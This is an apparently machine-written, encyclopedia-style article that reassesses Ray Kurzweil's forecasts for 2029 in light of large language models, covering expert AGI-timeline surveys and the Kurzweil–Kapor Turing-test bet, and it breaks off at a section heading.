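# Kurzweil's forecasts for 2029, reassessed after large language models

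## What Kurzweil forecast for 2029

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer who has published forecasts about computers since 1990. His companies produced a reading machine for the blind in 1976 and, in 1984, a synthesizer that imitates acoustic instruments. Time reported that he held 39 patents and that Bill Gates knew nobody better at forecasting where AI would go.

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. He made it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and repeated it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). The same books contain dozens of other claims about roughly the same period, on brain implants, microscopic robots, life expectancy and jobs. Some of these are much easier to check than the Turing test forecast.

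In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game, now known as the Turing test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person, without seeing either, and has to work out which is which. The computer, as Kurzweil puts it in *A (Kind of) Turing Test*, tries to trick the judge into picking it as the human. Turing did not settle how to run such a test, which causes much of the difficulty in judging the 2029 forecast.

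The term "singularity" is borrowed from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function has no defined value, and from physics, where it means the centre of a black hole. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge popularised its use for the arrival of entities with greater than human intelligence, which he expected to set off a runaway process. Kurzweil instead uses it for the point at which people merge with AI by linking their brains to computers elsewhere, multiplying their intelligence millions of times. He expects this in 2045. He says that people with today's brains cannot picture what follows, but he does not claim that any rate of change becomes infinite. He treats machines matching human intelligence as a separate event, about sixteen years earlier, so success on that forecast would leave the singularity forecast open.

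### The world of 2029, as Kurzweil saw it in 1999

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil devoted a chapter each to 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He wrote them in the present tense, as if reporting from that year, and closed each with a conversation between himself and Molly, a fictional woman who lives in that year. The claims in the 2029 chapter are therefore mostly about the state of the world in 2029, so a machine that reached a given level in 2025 and kept it would still satisfy them. Kurzweil acknowledged that these chapters were looser than the rest of the book, telling Molly that they are more fun to write because "at least there are fewer references to look up."

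Kurzweil mentions the Turing test twice in the main text for 2029, first expressing doubt about the tests and then about what passing them would prove. In the first passage, computers "appear to be passing" forms of the test that human and nonhuman authorities accept as valid, "although controversy on this point persists." In the second, computers routinely pass "apparently valid" forms of the test, but people dispute whether machine intelligence equals human intelligence "in all of its diversity." Read literally, the 1999 forecast comes true if machines pass respectable tests in 2029 while experts still argue about whether it matters. People usually remember the forecast as "AI will equal human intelligence by 2029", which is a stronger claim and easier to refute.

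Kurzweil had long expected that it would be unclear when a computer had passed the Turing test. In *Passing the Turing Test*, from his 1990 book, he made up a news story in which university scientists announce the achievement and Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, admits he was wrong. Kurzweil then remarked that the real event would almost certainly not be covered that way. His 1999 chapter on 2019 describes an intermediate stage with widespread reports of computers passing the test, but in versions that do not meet the criteria of knowledgeable observers. In that chapter, the character Molly has just served as a judge. She needed about twenty minutes to become fairly sure which contestant was the computer, and a few of the less sophisticated judges had no idea.

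Kurzweil also forecast that by 2029 most communication involving a human would be between a human and a machine. Machines would say that they are conscious, and people would largely believe them.

**Breadth of intelligence.** Kurzweil wrote, without hedging, that in 2029 "it is difficult to cite human capabilities of which machines are incapable," a claim that goes well beyond passing the Turing test. He forecast that computers would have read all available literature and multimedia material, would learn without people feeding them knowledge piece by piece, and would create significant new knowledge "with little or no human intervention." Many of the leading artists would be machines. He based these forecasts on an estimate that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations per second, and he expected $1,000 (in 1999 money) to buy a thousand times that capacity in 2029. He was more cautious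 about neuroscience, and expected researchers to have decoded many of the brain's specialised regions by then, though fewer than half.

**Implants.** In Kurzweil's 2029, engineers have "perfected" direct neural pathways for high-bandwidth connection to the brain, which let a computer take over or strengthen functions such as long-term memory. People wear displays in their eyes, as permanent implants or something like contact lenses. Cochlear implants, once only for people with hearing loss, are everywhere and connect their users to the network in both directions. Kurzweil is inconsistent about implants that improve perception, memory and reasoning, which are only "becoming available" in one passage and already "widely available" a page or so later. He ruled out downloading knowledge into a brain by then, and even with her implants, Molly has had to spend three years studying for a place at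 a government commission's meetings.

**Nanotechnology.** Kurzweil forecast that microscopic robots would carry computers with the speed and capacity of a human brain. Industry would use them widely, and medicine would be starting to. In the bloodstream, these nanobots (robots small enough to travel through the finest blood vessels) would serve as scouts and, "to a limited extent", make repairs. Molly is less enthusiastic than the main text. She calls nanotechnology "still fairly limited" and says that the nanobots in people's blood mostly diagnose. The medical forecast is fairly modest, but it presupposes something much more ambitious, a speck-sized computer as powerful as a human brain.

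**Health.** Kurzweil wrote of 2029 that human life expectancy "continues to increase and is now around 120 years." He did not hedge this with "appears" or "beginning to," and it may be the number in the chapter most open to being proved wrong. He also wrote that technology would have essentially eliminated the handicaps that go with most disabilities, and Molly adds that doctors can prevent or reverse most diseases.

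Kurzweil forecast that in 2029 there would be "almost no human employment in production, agriculture, and transportation" and that education would be the largest profession. He expected the basic necessities of life to be within reach of the vast majority of a population of around 12 billion.

### What he changed in 2005 and 2024

*The Singularity Is Near* has no year-by-year chapters and makes fewer claims about 2029. In it, Kurzweil forecast that supercomputers would have the hardware to emulate human intelligence by about 2010, and that machines the size of a personal computer would have it by about 2020. He expected working software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and said computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

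In 1999 Kurzweil had distinguished between passing the test and equalling people, but in 2005 he wrote that a pass would indicate "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". He also expected faster progress in understanding the brain. He now forecast a detailed understanding of all its regions within two decades, or by about 2025, whereas in 1999 he had expected scientists to understand less than half of them by 2029. He also forecast that nanobots would scan the brain from inside during the 2020s.

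Kurzweil based the dates on an extrapolation of how much computing power money will buy and on the expectation that researchers will learn the brain's methods quickly enough to copy them into software. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs this argument step by step. Kurzweil regarded the hardware as necessary but not sufficient, and the software as the more critical part.

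Kurzweil forecast that by the early 2030s the computing power built each year would roughly equal that of all living human brains. He placed the singularity in the mid-2040s, when it would be a billion times greater. AI Impacts objects that if the singularity is a particular event, it is hard to see why it should happen only at that multiple, or why the developments of the early 2030s would not already count as a profound disruption. The objection seems right, because a billion is just a round number and Kurzweil's argument gives no reason to expect daily life to change at that point. Other claims in the book's opening list of principles are undated there, including the claims that nanobots will reverse ageing and that billions of nanobots in the brain's capillaries will extend human intelligence.

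In 2024 Kurzweil kept both 2029 and 2045. "So we have kept on schedule for the Singularity," he wrote in the introduction. He took passing a "valid" Turing test to mean that an AI had mastered language and commonsense reasoning as people possess them, and he pointed to the stricter-than-usual rules of his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. A program that could solve any mathematics problem instantly would give itself away, he added, so a successful contestant would have to act less intelligent than it is. He argued that by the time a machine passes, AI will already be far beyond the best humans in most fields, whereas his 1999 forecast was compatible with machines that passed while still falling short of people in some areas.

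He also argued that the debate never ends because everyone discounts an achievement once a machine has managed it. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an expert on AI and cognitive science at MIT, said that describing the content of an image would be among the hardest things to ask of a machine, and that the breakthrough was at least two decades away. The next month, Google showed a system that could do it. By Kurzweil's account, Poggio then questioned whether this was true intelligence. Kurzweil may well be right about this habit, but not every doubt about a test is an example of it, since some tests are easy to pass for the wrong reasons.

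Kurzweil quietly scaled back or delayed his physical forecasts. He had forecast "perfected" high-bandwidth connections to the brain for 2029, but the 2024 introduction forecast "simple" brain–computer interfaces (devices that read signals from the brain or send signals into it) that would affect daily life much as smartphones do, some time in "the coming decade." He placed the link between the upper layers of the brain and computers in the cloud in the 2030s, when he also expected nanotechnology to mature. On health, he wrote that biotechnology would cure diseases and "meaningfully extend people's healthy lives" in the coming decade. That target is too vague to miss by much, unlike his earlier figure of 120 years. The end point of his forecasts has not changed since 2005, but several of the steps toward it have moved later or become vaguer.

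How far anyone can check these claims when the time comes varies a good deal.

| Source | Wording in brief | Date | How testable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil 1999 | Computers routinely pass apparently valid Turing tests; people still dispute whether they equal human intelligence | 2029 | Only under agreed rules; the part about dispute is almost certain to hold |
| Kurzweil 2005 | Computers pass the Turing test, which indicates intelligence indistinguishable from human | End of the 2020s | The pass, under agreed rules; what it indicates remains a matter of argument |
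| Kurzweil 2024 | An AI passes a valid Turing test and so has human language and common sense | 2029 | Fairly well, because the bet with Kapor has written rules |
| Kurzweil 1999 | It is difficult to name a human capability that machines lack | 2029 | Partly; people will disagree about "difficult" |
| Kurzweil 1999 | Machines create significant new knowledge with little or no human intervention | 2029 | Partly; it turns on "significant" and "little" |
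| Kurzweil 1999 | $1,000 in 1999 money buys 2 × 10¹⁹ calculations per second | 2029 | Well, given a rule for what counts as a calculation |
| Kurzweil 1999 | Researchers have decoded many brain regions, but fewer than half | 2029 | Poorly; it needs a standard for "decoded" |
| Kurzweil 2005 | Researchers understand all brain regions in detail | About 2025 | Better, since one region that nobody understands refutes it |
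| Kurzweil 1999 | High-bandwidth brain connections are perfected; implants for memory and reasoning are becoming available | 2029 | Well; such products exist or they do not |
| Kurzweil 2024 | Simple brain–computer interfaces affect daily life as smartphones do | By about 2034 | Well, by counting users |
| Kurzweil 1999 | Microscopic robots with a brain's computing power are common in industry and new in medicine | 2029 | Well |
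| Kurzweil 1999 | Life expectancy is around 120 years | 2029 | Very well, from official statistics |
| Kurzweil 1999 | Almost nobody works in production, agriculture or transportation | 2029 | Very well, from employment statistics |
| Kurzweil 1999 | Machines say they are conscious and people largely accept it | 2029 | Partly, by opinion survey |
| Kurzweil 2024 | People link the upper layers of their brains to the cloud | 2030s | Well |
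| Kurzweil 2005, Kurzweil 2024 | The singularity | 2045 | Poorly; no single event marks it |

The claims that made Kurzweil famous are a little hard to judge quickly, because most of them depend on how their terms are defined. Official statistics could settle some of his other claims, mostly those about the human body and jobs.

### Claims that do not belong to 2029

Popular accounts tend to assign all these forecasts to one year, and even the publisher's jacket for the 2024 book differs slightly from the text. On the jacket, AI exceeds human levels of intelligence by the end of the decade, and brains connect directly to AI by 2045. In the text, the milestone for 2029 is the Turing test, the brain connection comes in the 2030s, and by 2045 people have extended their minds millions of times over.

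Kurzweil gave several of his more spectacular ideas even later dates. In 2005 he expected the technology for copying an individual mind into a computer to arrive by about 2040. In his 1999 chapter on 2099, he described life without a natural limit, writing that life expectancy was no longer a viable term for intelligent beings, and a world in which software-based people far outnumber biological ones. These books do not claim that people will be immortal by 2029, so human mortality that year would not count against their forecasts.

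Misremembering can also work in Kurzweil's favour. A list of only the Turing test and human-level AI (AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work) omits three forecasts he explicitly dated to 2029: a life expectancy of 120, the near-disappearance of transport jobs and the perfected brain connections.

### Why language models reopened the question

For most of the time since 1999, there was little to reassess, because no computer could hold an open-ended typed conversation well enough to make the central forecast look close. Large language models (LLMs) changed that. An LLM is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. During training, the network repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, and each error leads to a small adjustment in the strengths of the connections that makes the right continuation more likely next time. Developers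 then usually train it further to follow instructions. Kurzweil's line about computers that have read all available literature is a reasonable description of where such training is heading, though he had not described this method.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chat service built on an LLM, in November 2022. Researchers had worked with language models for years, but now anyone with a web browser could question one on any subject and judge the replies. This was roughly the situation Turing had described, without the human competitor or the need to guess. ChatGPT could also write essays and computer code, so it was relevant to Kurzweil's forecast about breadth as well as the one about conversation. It had no direct bearing on his forecasts about nanobots or life expectancy, and can make those more credible only by increasing trust in his general method.

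Forecasters were already moving toward Kurzweil's date. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts, taken together, did not expect human-level machine intelligence until around 2060. While he was writing his early drafts, the consensus among the hobbyist forecasters on Metaculus was somewhere between the 2040s and the 2050s. By May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, it had reached 2029, his own date. It later went as low as 2026, which he noted put him "technically in the slow-timelines camp."

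## Three views of the forecasts since 2022

Kurzweil usually starts the history of his 2029 date with a conference at Stanford University, where he says experts put human-level AI a century away. The story is his main evidence that he saw something the rest of the field missed.

### The Stanford conference

Kurzweil has told several versions of the story. In the *Ray Kurzweil* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast in September 2022, he dated the conference to 1999 and said Stanford held it because his prediction had alarmed people there. He said the organisers took the first poll of AI experts worldwide on this question. The average answer was 100 years, and 20% thought it would never happen. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* in June 2024, he said about a thousand people came, and everybody agreed it would happen eventually but nobody expected it within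 30 years.

By March 2025 Kurzweil was dating the conference to 2000 and speaking of several hundred experts. In a talk transcribed on LifeArchitect's page *Ray Kurzweil*, he said that about 80% of them agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, now a common term for human-level AI) would come, but "I was the only person that felt it would happen by 2029." A year later, RIA Novosti quoted him giving the figure of 1,000 people again. Some journalists repeat the gist without checking it. In February 2026 the Hungarian news site Origo wrote that scientists in 1999 had expected to wait at least a hundred years.

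The event that fits best is a symposium at Stanford on 1 April 2000 called "Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100?" Someone using the name Zero Powers (2000) announced it online five days earlier in *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100?*, naming the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter as the organiser and saying that anyone could attend for free. According to the webcast description in Foresight Institute's *Controversial Spiritual Robots debate now online*, two 1999 books prompted the symposium, one by Kurzweil and one by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

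Several attendees wrote accounts of the symposium. Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), dated four days later, puts the crowd at 700 to 800, which fits Kurzweil's numbers fairly well. But these were members of the public who came on a Saturday, so they hardly count as a panel of experts. That report mentions no poll about dates, and neither does Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines* or Craig Kaplan's notes on each speaker, which appear in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000). In a comment under the Slashdot summary, one attendee described a show of hands, but it was about whether nanotechnology favours attack or defence.

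The speakers' opinions partly support Kurzweil's story. John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms (programs that evolve solutions by variation and selection), expected intelligent machines eventually but doubted they would arrive even by 2100. "Progress in software has not followed Moore's law," he said, referring to the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He also said that predictions 30 years ahead had always failed unless a strong theory supported them.

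Moravec, however, speaking on the same stage, gave a timeline close to Kurzweil's. In organism.earth's transcript of *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, he expects robots to progress from roughly the level of a lizard to abstract reasoning over "thirty years, thirty, forty years even." He said this was about the same time scale the other speakers had used. That would put abstract reasoning in the 2030s, or perhaps the 2040s if he was counting from the first household robots he hoped to see by 2010.

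Hofstadter also admitted to having stacked the panel, and nobody on it thought intelligent machines impossible, so if 20% of some group answered "never," it was a different group. The Ceptual Institute report calls the symposium the second in an impromptu series, so the poll may have taken place at the earlier gathering or at another conference altogether. The AI researcher Donald Michie had already conducted such a poll in 1973, surveying 67 experts (Clark 2017). The records from 2000 support Kurzweil's account of the scepticism he faced, but the only source for the hundred-year average is his memory.

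### Expert forecasts before ChatGPT

Even without the anecdote, later surveys show well enough that Kurzweil's date was early compared with other forecasts. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, the organisers asked when computers would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports that 41% answered "more than 50 years" and another 41% "never." However, the poll was informal, many respondents were probably students, and some may have thought the question was partly about consciousness.

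In 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, surveyed people at a conference on the effects of AGI. Their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom later asked the hundred most-cited living AI scientists when there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was again 2050, but the mean was 2072 because some respondents gave very late dates. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, reviewed the early surveys and judged this survey the only one that both reached mainly AI scientists outside the circle of AGI enthusiasts and chose them by an objective rule.

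The results depended heavily on whom the pollsters asked. At a 2018 conference in Prague on human-level AI, 37% of respondents expected it within ten years and only 2% said never, according to the World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (2018). The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote on his website that he had looked through the conference site and saw "more large hats than cattle," though he conceded that most of the attendees had paying corporate or academic jobs.

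The writer Martin Ford found very different views in the same year, when he interviewed 23 prominent AI figures for a book published by Packt. He asked each for the year by which AGI would have at least a 50% chance of existing, and 18 gave one. The average was 2099, with Kurzweil's 2029 the earliest and Brooks's 2200 the latest. The interviews are better evidence that Kurzweil was isolated than the Stanford story is, although his date would have been quite ordinary in Prague.

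### Expert forecasts since

The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, which asks researchers who have published at leading AI venues when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence," meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the combined answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Over eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. The biggest change, twelve years, came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared.

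AI Impacts sent the latest survey to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 responses. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where it found names. If those researchers expect faster progress than their academic colleagues, a complete sample would have given a date earlier than 2042.

A larger problem is the wording of the question. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could automate every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years after the 2042 date for tasks. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts suggests that the definitions and the framing contribute to the gap, but does not otherwise know why it exists. So it would be unwise to treat 2042 as a precise measure of researchers' beliefs.

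Other forecasters use different criteria. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports median dates for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records on earlier questions. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance, so the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%. On Metaculus, the crowd's dates in July 2026 were August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for a stronger one.

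In the newest poll, Cybernews questioned 103 published researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% think AGI already exists, another 24.3% expect it within two years, and 19.4% expect it in three to five. The sample is too small to represent the field, but 22.3% would have been hard to imagine in 2018.

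| Forecasters | What has to happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio | Machines can automate every occupation | 50% chance by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
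| Metaculus, weaker question | One system passes a typed Turing test and set exams, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, stronger question | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, does well on exams and coding, and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| Cybernews, in Playtech | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training | 22% say now; 47% by late 2028; 66% by late 2031 |

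Whether Kurzweil's date still looks early depends on which of these definitions he meant, and his is among the strictest. In 2024 he told Science Friday that AGI is where "a computer can do anything a human can do." In another interview that October, he said AI would match and then exceed any human at everything. Those descriptions are closest to the AI Impacts question about tasks, where the 50% date is thirteen years after his. He also told Science Friday that "now everybody is saying" it will happen by 2029. Many people do predict that, but they usually mean something less demanding than his definition.

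### The case that Kurzweil is on course

Kurzweil has not changed his date for AI. At the HumanX conference in San Francisco on 7 April 2026, he said that AGI may be vaguely defined but will certainly arrive by 2029, as 이 (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun. He is writing a book, due in 2029, whose title translates as "AGI Is Here!"

Kurzweil told Science Friday that he got it right when others did not "because I have a graph." It shows the price-performance of computing, meaning the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. That number has risen steeply since 1939, through wars and recessions, while engineers moved from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He extended this trend to get 2029. He thinks other people went wrong because they expected progress to continue at its recent pace.

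Kurzweil's supporters have a good case. Many AI forecasters revise their dates whenever an impressive system comes out, but Kurzweil published his 2029 date in 1999 and kept it while the surveys moved toward it. He also stated his reasoning in advance, so critics can check the inputs. If he was right about the pace of computing when most of the field thought him rash, his supporters can reasonably question the field's instincts about his remaining forecasts.

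Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, makes the warmest case for the 2029 forecast. In Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, he recalls that people laughed at the date, and writes that after ChatGPT and GPT-4 it no longer sounds crazy but "inevitable." Diamandis has known Kurzweil for 20 years and founded Singularity University with him, so he is not a neutral judge. Vint Cerf of Google also endorses Kurzweil's 2024 book, but he only recommends it to people curious about the future.

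Some journalists have claimed more than the evidence supports. *Τι μορφή θα έχει η AI το 2029;*, published in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea in May 2026, said the 2029 forecast was apparently being confirmed "with mathematical precision." It describes the law of accelerating returns, Kurzweil's claim that information technologies improve exponentially, as a doubling every two decades. At that rate there would have been fewer than two doublings since 1999, too few to support his forecast.

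The weak point is Kurzweil's step from the graph to the year, which depends on a guess about how much computing a brain does. In the Science Friday interview he said he had figured on "about a trillion" calculations per second, 1/20,000 of his 1999 estimate. He may have misspoken. But if his estimate can change that much while the date stays the same, the date depends less on the graph than he suggests.

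### The case that only the AI date holds up

One can give Kurzweil credit for 2029 without accepting the rest. Different people have argued for parts of this position, some long before ChatGPT, and they might not agree with one another.

Kurzweil's AI date has not changed since 1999, but his date for longevity escape velocity has moved later. This is the point at which medicine adds at least a year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. At the South by Southwest festival in 2024, he promised it by 2029 for people who are diligent about their health. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes that promise in a sceptical chapter. By March 2025 he was saying 2032. In June 2024, March 2025 and April 2026, he said that medical progress currently gives back about four months per year. By his own account, then, the figure did not grow in almost two years, and it has to triple by 2032 to meet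 his revised date.

AI might arrive on time and the rest might not, plausibly because a company can copy an improved program to millions of users in a day, while researchers who want to show that a treatment slows ageing have to wait for people to age. A faster computer does not shorten that wait by much. Kurzweil argues that AI will simulate biology well enough to replace most of the waiting. It may, but nobody has yet shown this for ageing. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, from October 2026, similarly calls his plans for nanotechnology in the body and brain predictions rather than demonstrated capabilities.

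If an LLM passes a fair test in 2029, Kurzweil will have named the right year but been wrong about an important step on the way. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, a critical essay published in IEEE Spectrum years before ChatGPT, describes him as confident that researchers would have reverse-engineered the human brain by 2029 and would build their AI from what they learned, whereas LLMs came from training on text.

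In 2000, Holland gave the board game Go, which has vastly more possible positions than chess, as an example of a problem that faster chips would not solve. A program did beat one of the world's best players in 2016, but largely because it had learned which moves were worth considering. On this view, the software ideas were decisive and nobody could have predicted their arrival from a graph of computing costs, so Kurzweil's date was partly luck.

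Kurzweil can reply that he never tied the trend to one technique. At Stanford, according to the notes in Ceptual Institute, he showed that whenever one technology seemed to stall, another took its place. On this view, if researchers had failed with text, they would have found another approach, and cheaper computing would have helped with that too. This is a reasonable defence of the general trend but a weaker one of the particular year, because it gives no estimate of how long the next idea will take to appear.

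### The case that little has been vindicated

The harshest critics think it is too early to credit even Kurzweil's AI forecast. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, calls LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French outlet Alliancy reported in September 2026. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of LLMs, disputed that same month that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI, according to the Spanish newspaper Expansión. François Chollet, who designed a well-known set of reasoning puzzles for AI, argued in 2024 that the industry's fixation on LLMs had set AGI back five to ten years (Voss, 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). If they are right, fluent conversation is weak evidence that AI will soon match the rest of human intelligence.

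Others agree with them. Voss also cites a March 2025 survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In the Cybernews poll, 52.4% said AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. But neither question was about dates. Two thirds of the Cybernews respondents think AGI already exists or will within five years, so at least 18% must hold both opinions. Someone who believes that LLMs are insufficient can still expect the necessary breakthrough before 2030.

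Critics also complain that "human-level" has become an easier target, which seems true of the field in general. The 22% who told Cybernews that AGI already exists were comparing AI with a well-trained person on "a wide range" of tasks, a much lower standard than doing everything that any human can do. The complaint is less fair to Kurzweil, whose stated definition remains demanding, although he said in April that it may be vague, which leaves him room to relax it later. A reviewer of the 2024 book found his singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design" (*The Prophet*, The New Republic). That criticism fits his forecast for 2045 better than his forecast about the Turing test, which has written rules.

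Critics also point to Kurzweil's failed predictions. He claims to have been right on 86% of 147 predictions, according to TWiT's *Beyond AGI*. But *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that volunteers who graded his 1999 predictions for 2019 judged more than half of them strongly wrong. A forecaster who makes enough dated claims will get some famous ones right, and people talk about those. This may be the critics' best argument, since it would hold even after a clear success in 2029.

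Brooks, one of the critics, wrote that Kurzweil had once claimed we would have a singularity by 2029, but Kurzweil's books do not forecast that.

### What would settle the disagreement

Much of the disagreement is about facts that people can check, some before 2029. The most immediate question is whether a machine can fool judges who know its weaknesses and have hours to look for them, as Kurzweil expects. LeCun and Marcus could accept such a result and still deny that the machine matches people, so it also matters how much human mental work AI can do on tasks that weren't chosen to suit it.

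Another question is how much of the progress since about 2012 came from cheaper computing, and how much from new methods and far higher spending by companies. Kurzweil's graph covers only cheaper computing. If new methods and spending produced most of the progress, the date could still prove correct, but that would be little evidence about his other forecasts.

Kurzweil also expects exponential progress in implants, nanotechnology and life expectancy, so these areas provide a separate test of his forecasts. Steady gains of the kind he predicted would be strong evidence that he was right about more than AI. If there has been little progress, his supporters would need to explain why his law of exponential progress applies to software but not to the human body.

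The last question is how Kurzweil's full list of dated predictions compares with what a sensible person could have guessed at the time. A high score would mean little if most of the predictions were easy, but a modest score could be impressive if his successes were the ones nearly everyone else had ruled out.

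## The Kurzweil–Kapor bet and its rules

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. It was the first wager on Long Bets, which the Long Now Foundation runs to make people back their claims about the distant future with money. Long Bets' *Bet 1* states Kapor's position, that by 2029 no computer "will have passed the Turing Test." The stakes of $20,000 will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

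*Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002), the Wired feature that introduced Long Bets, gave the stake as $10,000, presumably counting one side only. The odds on a Long Bet are always even. Under the rules, both sides pay at the start, and the foundation invests the money and keeps half of the growth, so the winner's charity may receive well over $20,000. The foundation also decides who won when the date passes, according to the Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* (2020).

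Kapor was confident from the start and stayed so for years. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of Long Bets, wrote in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* that Kapor was willing to double, triple or quadruple the bet, with Kurzweil or anyone else. The rules, which Kurzweil drew up in consultation with Kapor, matter more than the sum because they make a vague forecast testable.

### What the two men argued

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) first argued that people have bodies and emotions and learn mostly from experience, with book learning as a layer on top. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people cannot fully put it into words and so never write it down. Kurzweil expected machines to acquire knowledge by reading scanned books, but Kapor replied that they could not learn tacit knowledge this way because books do not contain it. He thought scanning a library might produce a sort of idiot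 savant, which a judge would spot as easily as a human one.

Kapor could imagine a machine getting a perfect SAT score or winning at Jeopardy, because those depend on remembered facts. But he did not think it could survive questions from "a smart judge bent on exposing it" about how things taste and smell, or how it feels to be in a particular place. He also doubted that thinking is just information processing. Hormones regulate emotion, emotion regulates thought, and scientists understood little of how this worked. People had once compared the brain to a telephone switchboard, and he expected the comparison with a computer to become outdated too.

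Kurzweil's argument on the Long Bets page starts with language. In a written conversation, a judge can move quickly between subjects and touch on every part of human knowledge and experience, so Kurzweil thought that no set of tricks simpler than human intelligence would get a machine through a properly designed test. For the hardware, he got his usual figure of 20 million billion operations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 operations per second per connection. He expected ordinary silicon chips to reach it before 2020. For the software, he relied on neuroscience, as in his books, and wrote that researchers had already modelled about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions.

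Kurzweil argued that the brain's initial design must be simple enough for engineers to manage, responding to the worry that anything so complex would be too brittle to build. He estimated that the human genome, without its repetitions, holds only about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. Most of the brain's complexity, he said, comes from learning. A machine would need an education too, but it could get one much faster by reading.

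Kurzweil (2002) answered Kapor's points one at a time in *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”*, published the same day. He argued that machines would have bodies, real or virtual. He described emotion as the most complex thing people do, but said that brains produce it and researchers can study brains. He also said that whether the machine is really conscious does not matter, because the test measures performance. He called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling and agreed that most experience does not come from books, but replied that an AI could also learn by dealing with people and by watching them interact online.

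LLMs have damaged Kapor's argument on the point that Kurzweil conceded. They learned mainly from text, yet they can describe the smell of a hospital corridor or the embarrassment of forgetting a name, because people have written a great deal about what it is like to be a person. Kapor's argument also had a weakness unrelated to technology. The judge and the human contestants communicate only by text, so anything a person cannot put into words will also be missing from the human's answers. Tacit knowledge could still shape what people say, and a good judge might notice its absence, but the computer has to reproduce much less of it than Kapor supposed.

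His point about gaps has held up better. In two hours of questioning, one answer that no person would give may be enough for a judge to identify the computer, even if it is not ignorant in general. The idiot savant comparison also still partly applies, because a contestant that knows far too much would look suspicious.

LLMs also pose problems for Kurzweil. Their developers did not copy the brain, and, more seriously, LLMs cast doubt on his claim that no tricks would work. Kurzweil and Kapor both assumed that passing the test would take something close to the full range of human ability, and they disagreed about whether a machine could have it. LLMs raise the possibility that a machine might pass while lacking abilities that every adult has. In *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, published in Communications of the ACM, one commentator remarks that deceiving people has proved much easier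 than expected, which he thinks somewhat undermines the test. If the commentator is right, Kurzweil could be wrong about what passing requires and still win the bet.

Kurzweil also wrote that an AI would have to surpass human intelligence to pass, because it must defend a made-up life story while the humans can use their real ones. That argument seemed reasonable in 2002 but is less persuasive now, since inventing plausible people is among the easiest things for LLMs to do. Keeping the story consistent through two hours of hostile questioning is harder than inventing it.

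### How the test works

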